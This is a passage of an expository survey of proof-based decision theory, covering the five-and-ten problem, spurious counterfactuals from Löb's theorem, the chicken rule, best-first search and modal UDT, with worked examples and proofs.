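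Steps 2 and 4 hold only if PA can prove certain facts about the order of the agent's search. For step 4, PA must prove that if A = 10 → U = 0 has a proof, the agent finds it before any proof that gives the $10 a different payoff, including the straightforward proof of A = 10 → U = 10. For step 2, PA must prove that the agent finds the straightforward proof of A = 5 → U = 5 before any other proof about the $5. An agent that knows its search order may be able to prove both facts about itself, and Benson-Tilsen concludes that such self-knowledge is dangerous.

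### The first question about each action

To find exactly when the danger arises, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent a halting oracle, so that the outcome depends only on the order of the agent's questions, not on the length of the proofs.

The agent has finitely many actions, numbered from 1 to n. If it takes action i, the universe returns the utility uᵢ. The universe is simple enough that PA proves A = i → U = uᵢ for every action i, though the agent does not know in advance which utility is the true one. For each action it has a list of all possible utilities, in some fixed order, and it works like this:

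```
def A():
    for each action i:
        for each possible utility u, in the order listed for i:
            if PA proves "A() == i implies U() == u":
                record (i, u)
                go on to the next action
    return the i recorded with the largest u
           (if several are tied, the highest-numbered)
```

The list may be infinite, because the agent always gets a "yes" when it reaches the true utility, if not before.

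Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that in such a simple universe, an agent could get the right answer by considering what any program would receive for returning action i, without mentioning itself. He studies the more roundabout method because it is closer to how an agent would have to reason to recognise copies of itself by deduction, as UDT requires.

Let fᵢ be the first utility on the list for action i, so that the agent first checks whether PA proves A = i → U = fᵢ. The agent always records either fᵢ or the true utility uᵢ. Suppose it recorded some other number v. PA would then prove both A = i → U = v and A = i → U = uᵢ. Since U cannot have two values, PA would also prove A ≠ i, and so it would prove A = i → U = fᵢ vacuously. The agent would then have recorded fᵢ and never checked v. The order of the remaining utilities therefore makes no difference.

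The agent also always records the true utility of the action it takes. If it recorded a false utility for action i, PA would prove A ≠ i, and since PA is sound, the agent would not take that action. As in Slepnev's original agent, only the utilities recorded for untaken actions can be wrong.

### The $5 and the $10 in two orders

Let the $5 be action 1 and the $10 be action 2, so that the true utilities are 5 and 10.

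Suppose first that the agent starts by asking about 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, so f₁ = 5 and f₂ = 0. The oracle answers "yes" to the first question about the $5 because A = 5 → U = 5 is provable from the universe's code, so the agent records 5. If PA proves that the agent will not take the $10, then A = 10 → U = 0 is also provable, so the agent records 0 for the $10, compares 5 with 0, and leaves the $10. This implication is provable in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent will not take the $10. The oracle therefore answers "yes" to the question about 0, and the agent takes the $5 without asking whether the $10 yields 10, although PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10.

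Suppose that f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 10. The first question about the $10 gets a "yes", so the agent records 10. For the $5 it records either 0 or 5, and in both cases it takes the $10. PA can prove this, so it proves that the agent will not take the $5. The sentence A = 5 → U = 0 is therefore vacuously true and provable, and the agent records 0 for the $5. This spurious counterfactual is harmless because the agent would have taken the $10 anyway.

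If the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10, there are nine ways of choosing the two first questions. The table gives the bill that the agent takes in each case:

| First question | 0 for the $10 | 5 for the $10 | 10 for the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for the $5 | takes the $10 | takes the $10 | takes the $10 |
| 5 for the $5 | takes the $5 | takes the $10 | takes the $10 |
| 10 for the $5 | takes the $5 | takes the $10 | takes the $10 |

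Two of the nine orders fail. The number depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the $10 were action 1 and the $5 were action 2, ties would go to the $5 and five of the nine orders would fail.

### Domination and safety

Benson-Tilsen states a rule for any number of actions. Action k *dominates* action i if k's true utility, uₖ, and the first utility the agent checks for k, fₖ, are both greater than fᵢ, the first utility it checks for i. When two of these numbers are equal, the one for the higher-numbered action counts as greater, in line with the agent's tie-breaking rule. Likewise, when two actions have equal true utilities, the higher-numbered one counts as the better action.

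An action is *safe* if it dominates every better action and no worse action dominates it. The theorem is that there is always exactly one safe action, and that the agent takes it.

The proof compares two actions at a time. Let b be the better one and w the worse one.

First, suppose that w dominates b. If PA proves that the agent will not take b, the agent records f_b for b. It records either u_w or f_w for w, and both are greater than f_b, so it does not take b. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent will not take b. Since PA is sound, the agent does not take b. This is the general form of the five-and-ten problem.

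Now suppose that w does not dominate b, but the agent takes w anyway. It must have recorded the true utility u_w for w and something smaller for b. Since u_b is greater than u_w, the value recorded for b must be f_b, so f_b is smaller than u_w. Because w does not dominate b, f_w must be smaller than f_b.

PA can verify that the agent records f_b for b, because PA can check the proof that produced the "yes". Suppose PA proves that the agent will not take w. The agent would then record f_w for w, and since f_w is smaller than f_b, it would not take w. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent will not take w, which contradicts the assumption that it takes w.

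So for any two actions, the agent never takes the better one if the worse one dominates it, and otherwise never takes the worse one. By definition, the action that loses the comparison is also unsafe, so no two actions can both be safe. The agent always returns some action, and that action must have won all its comparisons, so it is the only safe one.

In the first of the two worked cases, the $5 dominates the $10, because its true utility and the first question about it are both 5, and the first question about the $10 is 0. In the second case it doesn't, because the first question about the $10 is 10. Someone who knows all the uᵢ and fᵢ can therefore predict the agent's choice without running the proof search, by going through the actions once and keeping the winner of each comparison.

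### Asking about the highest utility first

The order with f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 10 worked because it suited the payoffs. If the bills change places, so that action 1 yields 10 and action 2 yields 5, the same order fails. Action 2 now dominates action 1, because 5 and 10 are both greater than 0, and the agent takes the $5. The programmer must fix the order of the agent's questions without knowing which action is best. Benson-Tilsen therefore asks which orders guarantee the best result whatever the true utilities are, and concludes that the agent must ask about the highest possible utility first, for every action.

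This order is good enough. Let M be the highest possible utility, and let every fᵢ be M. The recorded value of the chosen action is always true, so if the agent records M for the action it takes, it gets M. If it records less than M for the action it takes, it cannot have recorded M for any other action. Every recorded value is then the true one, and the agent takes the action with the largest value.

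To show that no other order gives this guarantee, suppose that the first question about some action concerns a utility below the top. Let i be the action with the lowest fᵢ, and let k be any other action. The true utilities could satisfy uᵢ > uₖ > fᵢ, with every other action worth less than action i. Since fₖ is also greater than fᵢ, at least under the tie-breaking rule, action k dominates action i, so the agent does not take action i even though it is the best one. If utilities have no upper limit, the difference between uᵢ and the utility the agent gets can be arbitrarily large.

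This part of the proof assumes that uᵢ can always be made greater than uₖ. When there is a highest utility M, the tie-breaking rule allows one exception. The agent can safely ask about the second-highest utility first for the highest-numbered action, provided that it asks about M first for all the others. Another action would need a true utility of M to dominate the highest-numbered one, so the agent would lose nothing by taking that other action.

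The result applies to agents that record only one payoff per action. Slepnev's 2010 agent instead recorded every payoff it could prove and chose the largest. With a halting oracle, this would have the same effect as asking about the highest utility first, because only the largest provable payoff for each action affects the choice. The guarantee also requires that PA can prove the true payoff of every action. That is a strong assumption if the world contains other agents with similar oracles, since PA may be unable to prove what they will do.

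If there is no highest utility, Benson-Tilsen uses a formal symbol ∞ that counts as greater than every number, and has the agent ask about ∞ first for every action. The universe never returns ∞, so PA can prove A = i → U = ∞ only if it proves A ≠ i. If it did, the agent would record ∞ for action i and take either i or another action with ∞ recorded, which PA had proved it would not take. PA is sound, so this never happens. The oracle therefore always answers "no" to the first question, and the agent records the true utility of every action. Benson-Tilsen notes that asking about ∞ first is analogous to the chicken rule, which tells the agent to take an action at once if PA proves that it will not take it.

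## A rule that keeps the agent from proving its own choice

In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves from the universe's code that taking the $10 yields 10. If PA also proves that taking the $10 yields 0, it can combine the two statements to prove that the agent does not take the $10. Under the chicken rule, the agent checks whether its theory proves that it will not take some action before it compares any payoffs. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately.

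The rule appeared in December 2011, with a proof that it works, in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). In a comment there, Nesov recalls working it out in April, in the form "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The agent looks like this, where S is a formal theory such as PA and a halting oracle determines what S proves:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
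        if S proves "A() != a":
            return a
    for each action a:
        find a utility u such that
            S proves "A() == a implies U() == u"
        (if there is none, give up)
    return the action with the largest u
```

The name refers to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. The agent's code ensures that any proof that it will avoid an action has a false conclusion, so a theory that proves only true statements contains no such proof.

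### The proof that it works

Suppose that S is PA, and that the agent first tests a utility of 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10. Without the chicken rule, this order led Benson-Tilsen's agent to take the $5. With the rule, the agent checks whether PA proves A ≠ 5 or A ≠ 10 before testing any utilities. If either check succeeded, the agent would take an action that PA had proved it would not take. PA is sound, so both checks fail. The agent then records 5 for the $5. PA does not prove A = 10 → U = 0, because it would then also prove A ≠ 10, which the failed check rules out. The agent therefore tests the next utilities, records 10 for the $10, and takes it.

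The rule makes Löb's theorem harmless by removing the implication the theorem needs. A proof of A ≠ 10, which would otherwise make the agent leave the $10, now makes it take the $10, unless the agent has already reacted to a proof about the $5.

Slepnev's argument has two lemmas, which he states for Newcomb's problem but which apply more widely. The first is that for every action a, S proves A = a → U = uₐ, where uₐ is the payoff the universe gives for a. In simple worlds this follows from the code of U() alone. The second is that S proves no other payoff for any action. If S also proved A = a → U = v for some v ≠ uₐ, it would prove A ≠ a. The agent would then return either a or an action it had checked earlier, and in both cases S would have proved a falsehood. So the agent records the true payoff of every action and takes the best one.

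The first lemma is an assumption about the world. If S proves no payoff for some action, the agent gives up. One reader suggested counting such an action as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was reluctant to call the resulting agent optimal. Such worlds often come from games between non-identical players, and he had no good solution for those.

### Soundness, and what the oracle hides

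Slepnev originally wrote that a violation of the second lemma would make S inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that it would only make S unsound. A contradiction does follow if the agent checks the $10 first and PA proves A ≠ 10. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the first check succeeds and the agent takes the $10, which means A = 10. But if the agent checks the $5 second and PA proves A ≠ 5, a contradiction would also require PA to prove that the first check fails, meaning that A ≠ 10 has no proof. PA cannot prove that any sentence lacks a proof, because it would then prove its own consistency.

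The rule can therefore backfire when the theory is consistent but unsound. One example is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", which is consistent if PA is, even though the added axiom is then false. This theory proves that every sentence has a proof, including A ≠ 10, so it proves that the agent's first check succeeds and that A = 10, and hence that A ≠ 5. The first check actually fails, because a consistent theory that proves A = 10 does not prove A ≠ 10. The second check succeeds, and the agent takes the $5. Two commenters on the post proved more generally that if S is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, an agent with two actions takes whichever it checks second, regardless of the payoffs.

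S cannot prove the second lemma, because the lemma asserts that certain sentences have no proof in S. The proof that the agent takes the best action is therefore not in S, and the agent reacts only to proofs in S. This answers a reader of Slepnev's post who argued that the result undermines itself. The reader reasoned that a proof that the agent takes the best action also proves that it does not take the other, and that the rule should then make it take the other. If S is PA, the proof works in a stronger theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which proves that PA is sound. The agent could also use ZFC as S, but proving that it chooses well would then require a still stronger theory.

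PA can normally prove what a program returns, but the oracle prevents this. When the oracle answers "yes", there is a proof that PA can verify. When it answers "no", no proof exists, but PA cannot confirm that. The agent is still deterministic, but, as Slepnev notes, the oracle puts this determinism just beyond what PA can prove.

Another reader doubted that the set-up made sense, since a halting oracle is defined for ordinary programs and these programs call the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent asks the oracle only about proof searches, which are ordinary programs even if the sentences they try to prove are about programs that use an oracle.

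### Versions without an oracle

In a comment under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, one of the model's developers recalls that they started with versions that had time limits and adopted the oracle mainly to avoid an arbitrary limit. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) returned to ordinary programs and showed how to choose the limit. An ordinary program cannot prevent PA from proving what it does, but it only has to avoid finding such a proof before it decides.

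Suppose the honest proofs of A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 10 have length at most L. An agent that searches proofs in order of length will have found a payoff for each bill by the time it has covered length L. If it found a proof of A = 10 → U = 0 within that length, it could combine this proof with the honest one to get a proof of A ≠ 10 only slightly longer than 2L. So before it compares payoffs, the agent searches all proofs up to that greater length and takes any action that one of them rules out. A spurious proof of length L or less would therefore make it take the $10. PA can verify what an ordinary program returns, so it would then prove both A = 10 and A ≠ 10. If PA is consistent, there is no such spurious proof, and the agent correctly compares 5 with 10. PA does prove that this agent will not take the $5, but that proof is too long for the agent's check to find.

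The programmer has to know L. A commenter pointed out that the length of the check is part of the agent's code, so increasing it might lengthen proofs about the agent and so increase L. Nesov agreed. This does not happen in Newcomb's problem, where the honest proofs do not depend on how the agent works. In general, the programmer needs an L that is still large enough after the check has been set to match it.

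Nesov also tried to extend the rule to the actions of others, in a version of Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor and a powerful agent. The agent can simulate the predictor to learn what is in the boxes. It then expects the same contents whichever choice it considers, so it takes both boxes, and the predictor has to predict two-boxing. In Nesov's proposal, the predictor predicts one-boxing only if it can prove that the agent will take one box. The agent searches briefly for a proof that the predictor will predict one-boxing, and takes both boxes if it finds one. This is meant to keep the agent from knowing the predictor's decision while it works out how that decision depends on its own choice.

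Wei Dai objected that the agent could always get such a proof by simulating the predictor. Nesov answered that the search would be too short for that, so the agent would decide before it had run a simulation. Wei Dai also asked how an agent could tell which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov had no general method, and one of the open problems he listed was to prove that both players would one-box.

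### Self-knowledge and self-modification

Benson-Tilsen found the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself, though his own agents needed something like it to be sure of the best result. A comment under *Initial thoughts on dissolving couldness* presents the rule more favourably, as a way of dealing with the inconvenience that an agent able to know how its own algorithm behaves must account for this in how it thinks. The rule also leaves most of the agent's self-knowledge intact. The agent can't prove its choice in advance, but PA can still prove what would follow from each action, and the agent can learn its choice by making it.

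Benson-Tilsen also doubted whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule, though he left the question open. If the theory is sound, the first part of the program never returns anything, so an agent that trusted its theory might regard that part as dead code. But deleting it would change what PA can prove about the agent, and with the unlucky order of questions, the shortened program would take the $5. He added that the rule is hard to carry over to agents that use probabilities. The most direct analogue is to take at once any action that has probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical theories, this may only give such actions an infinitesimal probability.

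### How the agent comes to take the $5 in its own reasoning

Because PA does not rule out any action, adding "A = 5" or "A = 10" to it as an axiom creates no contradiction. In a comment on Slepnev's post, Nesov at first thought that this solved the problem of constructing counterfactual worlds, but he later found it less interesting. One could get much the same effect by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse. But making that replacement would require finding every place where the world depends on the agent, and anyone who could do that would already have solved the problem.

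The worlds that the rule produces are also strange. PA proves exactly those sentences that are true in all its models, including the nonstandard ones with extra "numbers". In some of these models, an extra number encodes a "proof" of a sentence that has no real proof. Consider a model in which the agent takes the $5. The agent's code and the real proofs about the payoffs are the same as in reality, so a comparison of payoffs would still favour the $10. Only the chicken rule can make the agent take the $5, so the model must contain a "proof" that the agent will not take it, which triggers the rule.

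This does no harm in the original problem, because the $5 bill is worth 5 whatever the agent's reason for taking it. It matters if the payoff depends on what PA can prove:

```
def U():
    if A() == 5: return 5
    if A() == 10:
        if PA proves "A() != 10": return 0
        return 10
```

Here the agent should take the $10. If it does, PA has not proved that it won't, since PA is sound, and the universe pays 10. But an agent that uses PA with the chicken rule takes the $5:

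1. Suppose that PA proves A = 10 → U = 0. It also proves A = 5 → U = 5, from the code of U().
2. If the agent gets past the chicken rule, it records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and takes the $5. It cannot record other payoffs, because a second provable payoff for either action would have triggered the rule.
3. So the agent takes the $10 only if the rule makes it do so, which means that PA proves A ≠ 10. The universe then pays 0.
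4. Therefore A = 10 → U = 0 is true if it is provable. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves A = 10 → U = 0.

The agent compares 0 with 5 and takes the $5. The rule prevents PA from proving A ≠ 10, as intended, but the value for the $10 is still wrong. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains another wrong implication about an action that PA does not rule out.

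An agent that searched for proofs in ZFC, a stronger theory than PA, would value the $10 correctly. ZFC proves that PA is sound, and therefore that if the agent takes the $10, PA has not proved that it won't. The failure returns if the universe also checks for proofs in ZFC.

Another reply is that every agent does badly in some world designed against it, such as one that penalises any agent for acting as a particular program would. The comparison is not very reassuring. An agent running that program would intuitively have been penalised whatever the program returned, but the agent in the modified five-and-ten problem could have had the $10 by taking it. It also has no warning that anything is wrong, because PA proves exactly one payoff for each bill.

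Nonstandard models also explain why the order of the first checks can matter when two agents meet. In March 2013 a contributor to LessWrong described a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that are identical except that the first checks "defect" before "cooperate" and the second checks "cooperate" before "defect". In some models of PA, PA is "inconsistent" and every sentence has a "proof", so each agent takes the action it checks first. The first agent defects and gets the highest payoff, say 5, while the second cooperates and gets 0. Since PA proves only what is true in all its models, it cannot prove that the first agent gets anything other than 5 if it defects, or that the second gets anything other than 0 if it cooperates.

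If the first agent found a payoff for both of its actions, it would defect and get 5, which requires the second agent to cooperate. But the second agent would not cooperate for 0 when defecting gives it more. So the first agent cannot find a payoff for both actions, and it gives up. Slepnev had claimed only that his result extends to a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents. It would not help in general if each agent reacted to the first suitable theorem in a list of all theorems, because the two lists might be in different orders.

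### Proofs about something other than the action

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, and only then. Brain scans might let us prove that the agent will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. We could also prove that if it chooses 10, it will picture 10. If we then suppose that it chooses 10, it pictures both numbers, which is a contradiction, so any payoff follows. The post makes the same argument about a perfect predictor, whose prediction we might prove without first proving anything about the choice. It concludes that the chicken rule does not help, because the agent never proves anything about its action, only about things correlated with it.

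A reader suggested imagining two worlds, one in which the agent pictures and chooses 5 and one in which it pictures and chooses 10. The post's author answered that the agent in the example actually takes the 5 and is considering what would happen if it took the 10.

Slepnev's version of the rule can handle the example. If S proves that the agent will picture only 5, and that it pictures 10 whenever it chooses 10, then S also proves that it will not choose 10. The oracle detects that this proof exists, and the agent chooses 10. So a sound S cannot prove both statements about an agent that follows the rule. The objection is stronger against an agent without an oracle, whose check might stop before it finds the proof that the agent will not choose 10.

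The post also calls the rule a hack, because it rules out one contradiction without defining how to construct counterfactuals. The modified five-and-ten problem supports this complaint, since its agent avoids the contradiction but still gets the wrong value. When Slepnev introduced the rule, he too thought the bigger problem was that nobody could say exactly how "silly" counterfactuals differ from "serious" ones.

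In 2023 another contributor to LessWrong independently arrived at the same idea, and thought that giving the agent an oracle whose answers its theory could not determine was a bit like cheating. A reader pointed out the 2011 version and added that the rule is unnecessary if the agent is formulated in provability logic, the logic of statements about what is provable.

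## Decision rules that rely only on the action actually taken

The chicken rule protects the agent by changing what its theory can prove. An agent can also avoid the five-and-ten problem by limiting which implications it relies on. As with Slepnev's first agent, if a sound theory proves that an action implies an outcome and the agent takes that action, the outcome occurs, because taking the action makes the antecedent true. The agent can therefore be misled only if its choice depends on implications about actions it does not take.

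### Satisficers and meliorizers

Fallenstein makes this point in the 2013 note by comparing Slepnev's agent with one from a paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff from the same year. Their agent has a goal G and takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves G. It does not consider what any other action would achieve.

An agent whose goal G is to get at least some fixed utility is a *satisficer*. Let the goal be U ≥ 7, and suppose that the agent takes the $5. It must then have found a proof of A = 5 → U ≥ 7. But taking the $5 yields a utility of 5, so this implication would be false, and a sound theory cannot prove it. The agent therefore does not take the $5. It takes the $10, because the universe's code gives a short proof of A = 10 → U ≥ 7. PA may then also prove A = 5 → U ≥ 7 vacuously, but the agent cannot find that proof in time to act on it.

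A satisficer's performance depends on its goal. With the goal U ≥ 3, it might take the $5, which meets the goal. With the goal U ≥ 12, it finds no proof and takes neither bill.

A maximiser that settles on one number per action has no such protection, because it compares the utility of the action it takes with those of the actions it rejects. Fallenstein considers whether this matters in practice, since realistic agents usually cannot find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best. The problem also affects a more modest agent, the *meliorizer*, which does not try to maximise. It has a fallback action, and takes another only if it can prove, within a time limit, that the other yields more.

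Suppose the agent's fallback is to take the $10. It takes the $5 instead if it finds proofs of A = 5 → U = m and A = 10 → U = n, for some numbers m and n with m > n. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a meliorizer with the $10 as its fallback, so their derivation applies here. If the search is long enough, the agent finds a spurious proof about the $10 and takes the $5. Fallenstein adds that Slepnev's biased proof source is easy to adapt to produce such a proof.

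The agent thus gets less than its fallback, which it could have had without proving anything. Making the $5 the fallback removes the problem, as it did for Demski and Garrabrant's agent.

A programmer who knows the fallback's value can repair the rule by writing that value into the code. If the fallback is worth 10, the agent takes another action only if that action provably yields more than 10. This agent is a satisficer with a fallback, and it never gets less than 10. But the programmer must evaluate one of the actions in advance, which is part of what the agent was supposed to do.

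### Starting from the best outcome

A satisficer can do without a fixed goal if it begins with the highest possible utility and lowers its aim step by step. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe such an agent under the name "proof-based UDT". It has a finite list of actions and a finite list of possible outcomes, and a halting oracle tells it what PA proves:

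```
def A():
    for each utility u, from highest to lowest:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves "A() == a implies U() == u":
                return a
    return the first action
```

This is a *best-first search*, in which the agent checks the highest utility for every action before it checks any lower one. Benson-Tilsen's theorem about search order also favours starting with the highest utility, but his agent records a value for every action and then compares them, whereas this one acts on the first proof it finds.

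The agent always gets at least as much utility as PA can prove for any action. Suppose that PA proves A = i → U = u for some action i. The agent checks pairs in descending order of utility, so it stops at this pair or an earlier one, with a proof that its action yields some utility v ≥ u. It takes that action, which makes the antecedent true, so it gets v.

In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves that taking the $10 yields 10, so the agent gets 10. A proof that taking the $10 yields 0 could not stop the agent, because it checks for a payoff of 10 before any other payoff. But what PA can prove about the agent depends on which bill the agent checks first.

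Suppose the agent first checks whether PA proves A = 5 → U = 10. If PA did, the agent would take the $5 and get 5, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So PA does not prove it. The agent then checks whether PA proves A = 10 → U = 10, finds that it does, and takes the $10. PA cannot prove that the agent takes the $10. If PA proved A = 10, it would also prove A ≠ 5, and A = 5 → U = 10 would follow vacuously. The agent would then take the $5 after PA had proved that it takes the $10.

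If the agent checks the $10 first, the answer is "yes" and it takes the $10 at once. PA can verify this, so it proves A = 10 and A ≠ 5. It therefore also proves that taking the $5 yields 10, or any other amount. These spurious implications are harmless because the agent has already returned the best action.

Soares and Fallenstein prove a general version of this. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, then PA also proves that if the agent takes it, the agent gets the highest utility on the list. The agent therefore takes an action for which PA proves this, and gets that utility. So either the agent gets the highest utility on the list, or PA does not rule out any of its actions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a longer treatment, omits the first possibility and concludes that PA never rules out an action. The case with the $10 checked first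 shows that this conclusion is too strong. It does hold if the list includes a utility that no action yields, such as 20. If PA ruled out either bill, the agent would have to get 20, which is impossible.

The agent needs no separate chicken rule, because a proof that it will not take an action becomes a proof that the action yields the top utility, which gives the agent a reason to take it.

Like Slepnev's original agent, this one does not need to know where the universe contains copies of it. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents. Mutual cooperation gives each of them 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Causal decision theory holds the other player's action fixed and recommends defection, because if the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and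 defecting is worth 2p + 1. The proof-based agent first looks for an action that provably yields 3. It finds none, because PA proves that the two players act alike. It then finds that cooperating provably yields 2, so it cooperates.

Their longer paper applies the same program to blackmail. A researcher has the agent's source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. Under causal decision theory, the agent pays once the virus is out, because paying then costs less than refusing. The proof-based agent begins with the best outcome, losing nothing. PA proves that an agent that refuses never faces the virus, so the agent refuses.

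### When the method judges another program

The guarantee depends on the searching program being the same program whose action is in question. Soares and Fallenstein write the search as a function that takes the agent's code as input, so one can also give it another program's code and search for that program's best action.

One example is a program that always returns Low. Returning High would yield 3, Med 2 and Low 1. PA easily proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the search considers Med before High, it identifies Med as the best action, although High is better.

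The same thing happens with a program that always takes the $10. PA proves that the program does not take the $5, and so proves that if it takes the $5, the payoff is 10. If the search checks the $5 first, it returns the $5 as the best action, which is worse than what the program already does.

When the search evaluates a program that always returns Low, naming Med does not change what the program returns. The antecedent stays false, so soundness does not rule out a spurious implication.

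Soares and Fallenstein find this troubling even though it does not affect the agent's own choices. They wanted an account of what it means for an action to be the best one available, and it should apply to any agent. Anyone who replies that a program that always returns Low isn't choosing anything has to explain how complex a program must be before it counts as an agent. In the longer paper, they ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent.

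*Third-person counterfactuals*, a post on a forum for this research, names the two uses. A counterfactual is first-person if an agent considers it while deciding what to do, and third-person if someone uses it to judge whether another agent should have acted differently. Best-first search handles first-person counterfactuals by making the one it acts on come true, but it has no comparable way to handle third-person ones.

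### The agent as an equation

The agent can be written compactly in provability logic, which is used to investigate what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability in a restricted language (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). The logic's formulas consist of letters that stand for sentences, the usual connectives such as "and" and "not", and □ for "PA proves". If ⊥ stands for a contradiction, □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. This version of the agent is called *modal UDT* because logics with operators like □ are called modal logics.

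A formula that describes the agent has to mention the agent's own action, so it works like an equation with the action as the unknown. If the unknown occurs only inside the provability operator □, a theorem of provability logic guarantees that the equation has a solution, called a *fixed point*, and that all solutions are provably equivalent. Modal UDT meets this condition because it refers to its action only in statements about what PA proves. The universe may refer to the action directly, since it can run the agent. The agent can't also run the universe, because the two programs would then call each other forever.

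In the five-and-ten problem, let T be the sentence that the agent takes the $10, so that ¬T means that it takes the $5. The universe pays 10 if T is true and 5 otherwise. Suppose that the agent checks the $5 first:

1. The agent takes the $5 if PA proves "if I take the $5, I get 10", which is ¬T → T.
2. This implication is equivalent to T. So the agent takes the $5 if PA proves T.
3. Otherwise the agent asks whether PA proves "if I take the $10, I get 10", which is T → T. PA proves this, so the agent takes the $10.
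4. The agent therefore takes the $10 exactly when PA does not prove T. In symbols, T ↔ ¬□T.

Step 4 is the equation Gödel used in his incompleteness theorem for a sentence that is true exactly if it has no proof. Its solution is T ↔ ¬□⊥, so the agent takes the $10 if and only if PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so the agent takes the $10. PA cannot prove that the agent takes the $10, because it would then prove its own consistency.

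If the agent checks the $10 first, it starts by testing whether PA proves T → T. PA always does, so T is provable. The argument about the program gave the same result, but here the two cases come from solving an equation.

### What the optimality result assumes

The five-and-ten universe is unusually easy to reason about, because PA proves what each bill pays. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* extends a theorem about how well modal UDT does in other universes. The theorem covers *provably extensional* problems, those for which provability logic proves that the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how the agent chose it. This is one way to formalize the idea that a problem is fair.

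For every such problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA plus φ. To prove this, let φ state the outcome that each action really leads to. PA plus φ proves the payoff of every action. The agent gets at least the highest payoff that its theory proves for any action, so it gets the best of these payoffs.

The theorem shows that spurious implications will not keep an agent with a strong enough sound theory from the best action. It does not show that the agent can work out the payoffs, since φ can contain all the answers.

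The improved result compares modal UDT with any other decision theory that can be written in the same framework. If PA plus φ proves which action the other theory takes on a provably extensional problem and what outcome it gets, modal UDT does at least as well. According to a comment under the post, Fallenstein and Herreshoff simplified this further by showing that φ need not describe the particular problem and can be one of a series of increasingly strong consistency statements. The series begins with "PA is consistent" and "PA does not prove that PA is inconsistent". Every statement in it is true, and for any given problem, one far enough along the series is enough. According to another comment, the result should also hold for the version with an explicit chicken rule.

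The φ in the theorem depends on the problem, and no single φ works for every problem. For any decision theory in the framework, one can construct a universe that computes which action the theory would take there, then gives the second-best outcome to agents that take that action and the best outcome to agents that take another. This problem is provably extensional, since the outcome depends only on the action taken. An agent that uses the theory gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always takes the other action gets the best one. A version of modal UDT with a stronger formal theory can get the best outcome on the problem constructed against a weaker version, but a similar problem can be constructed against the stronger version.

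It is debatable whether this counts against the agent. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that the optimality result concerns whether another agent would have done better, not whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. By the second standard, the agent loses nothing in a universe designed to penalize agents with its decision theory, because the other action would not have earned it more.

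The assumption that the problem is provably extensional also excludes universes whose outcomes depend on what PA proves about the agent. One example is the modified five-and-ten problem, in which taking the $10 pays nothing if PA proves that the agent won't take it. Best-first search also fails on this problem, because the best provable outcome is still the $5.

Outside the provably extensional problems, there are pairs of universes in which no decision theory in the framework can succeed both times. Suppose that one universe gives the good outcome exactly if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and the other gives it exactly if PA proves that the agent takes action 2. A program that always takes action 1 succeeds in the first universe, and one that always takes action 2 succeeds in the second. A decision theory's choice, however, can depend on the universe only through what PA proves.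 If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, so the theory would take the same action in both universes. PA can prove this conditional statement. If PA also proved that the theory takes action 1 in the first universe and action 2 in the second, it would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. The theory therefore fails in at least one of the universes.

### Outcomes the theory cannot prove

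Best-first search finds the best outcome that the theory can prove for some action. If the theory proves nothing about any action, the agent returns the first action on its list. Soares and Fallenstein expect the method to have trouble in universes that involve chance or contain other agents searching for proofs about what this agent will do, because PA may be too weak to prove the outcomes there.

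More proofs do not always help, however. In a game due to Slepnev, a human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that player's own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor and writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent simulates the human and proves that writing 1 yields $1 and that writing anything larger yields nothing. It therefore writes 1 and receives $1, while the human, who is worse at predicting, receives $9.

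The "agent simulates predictor" problem, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can compute the prediction, has the same structure. Drescher described the difficulty, and Nesov tried to address it with a proposal about a weak predictor and a powerful agent. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* turns it into a theorem by giving one side more computing power and the other side stronger axioms, those of ZFC. The large box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor proves that the agent will take only that box, and is empty otherwise.

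In the favourable case, the agent has stronger axioms than the predictor. The agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to some large length, while the predictor searches through all proofs in PA.

1. The agent's search has a limit, so it always halts, and PA can prove which action it takes by checking the run.
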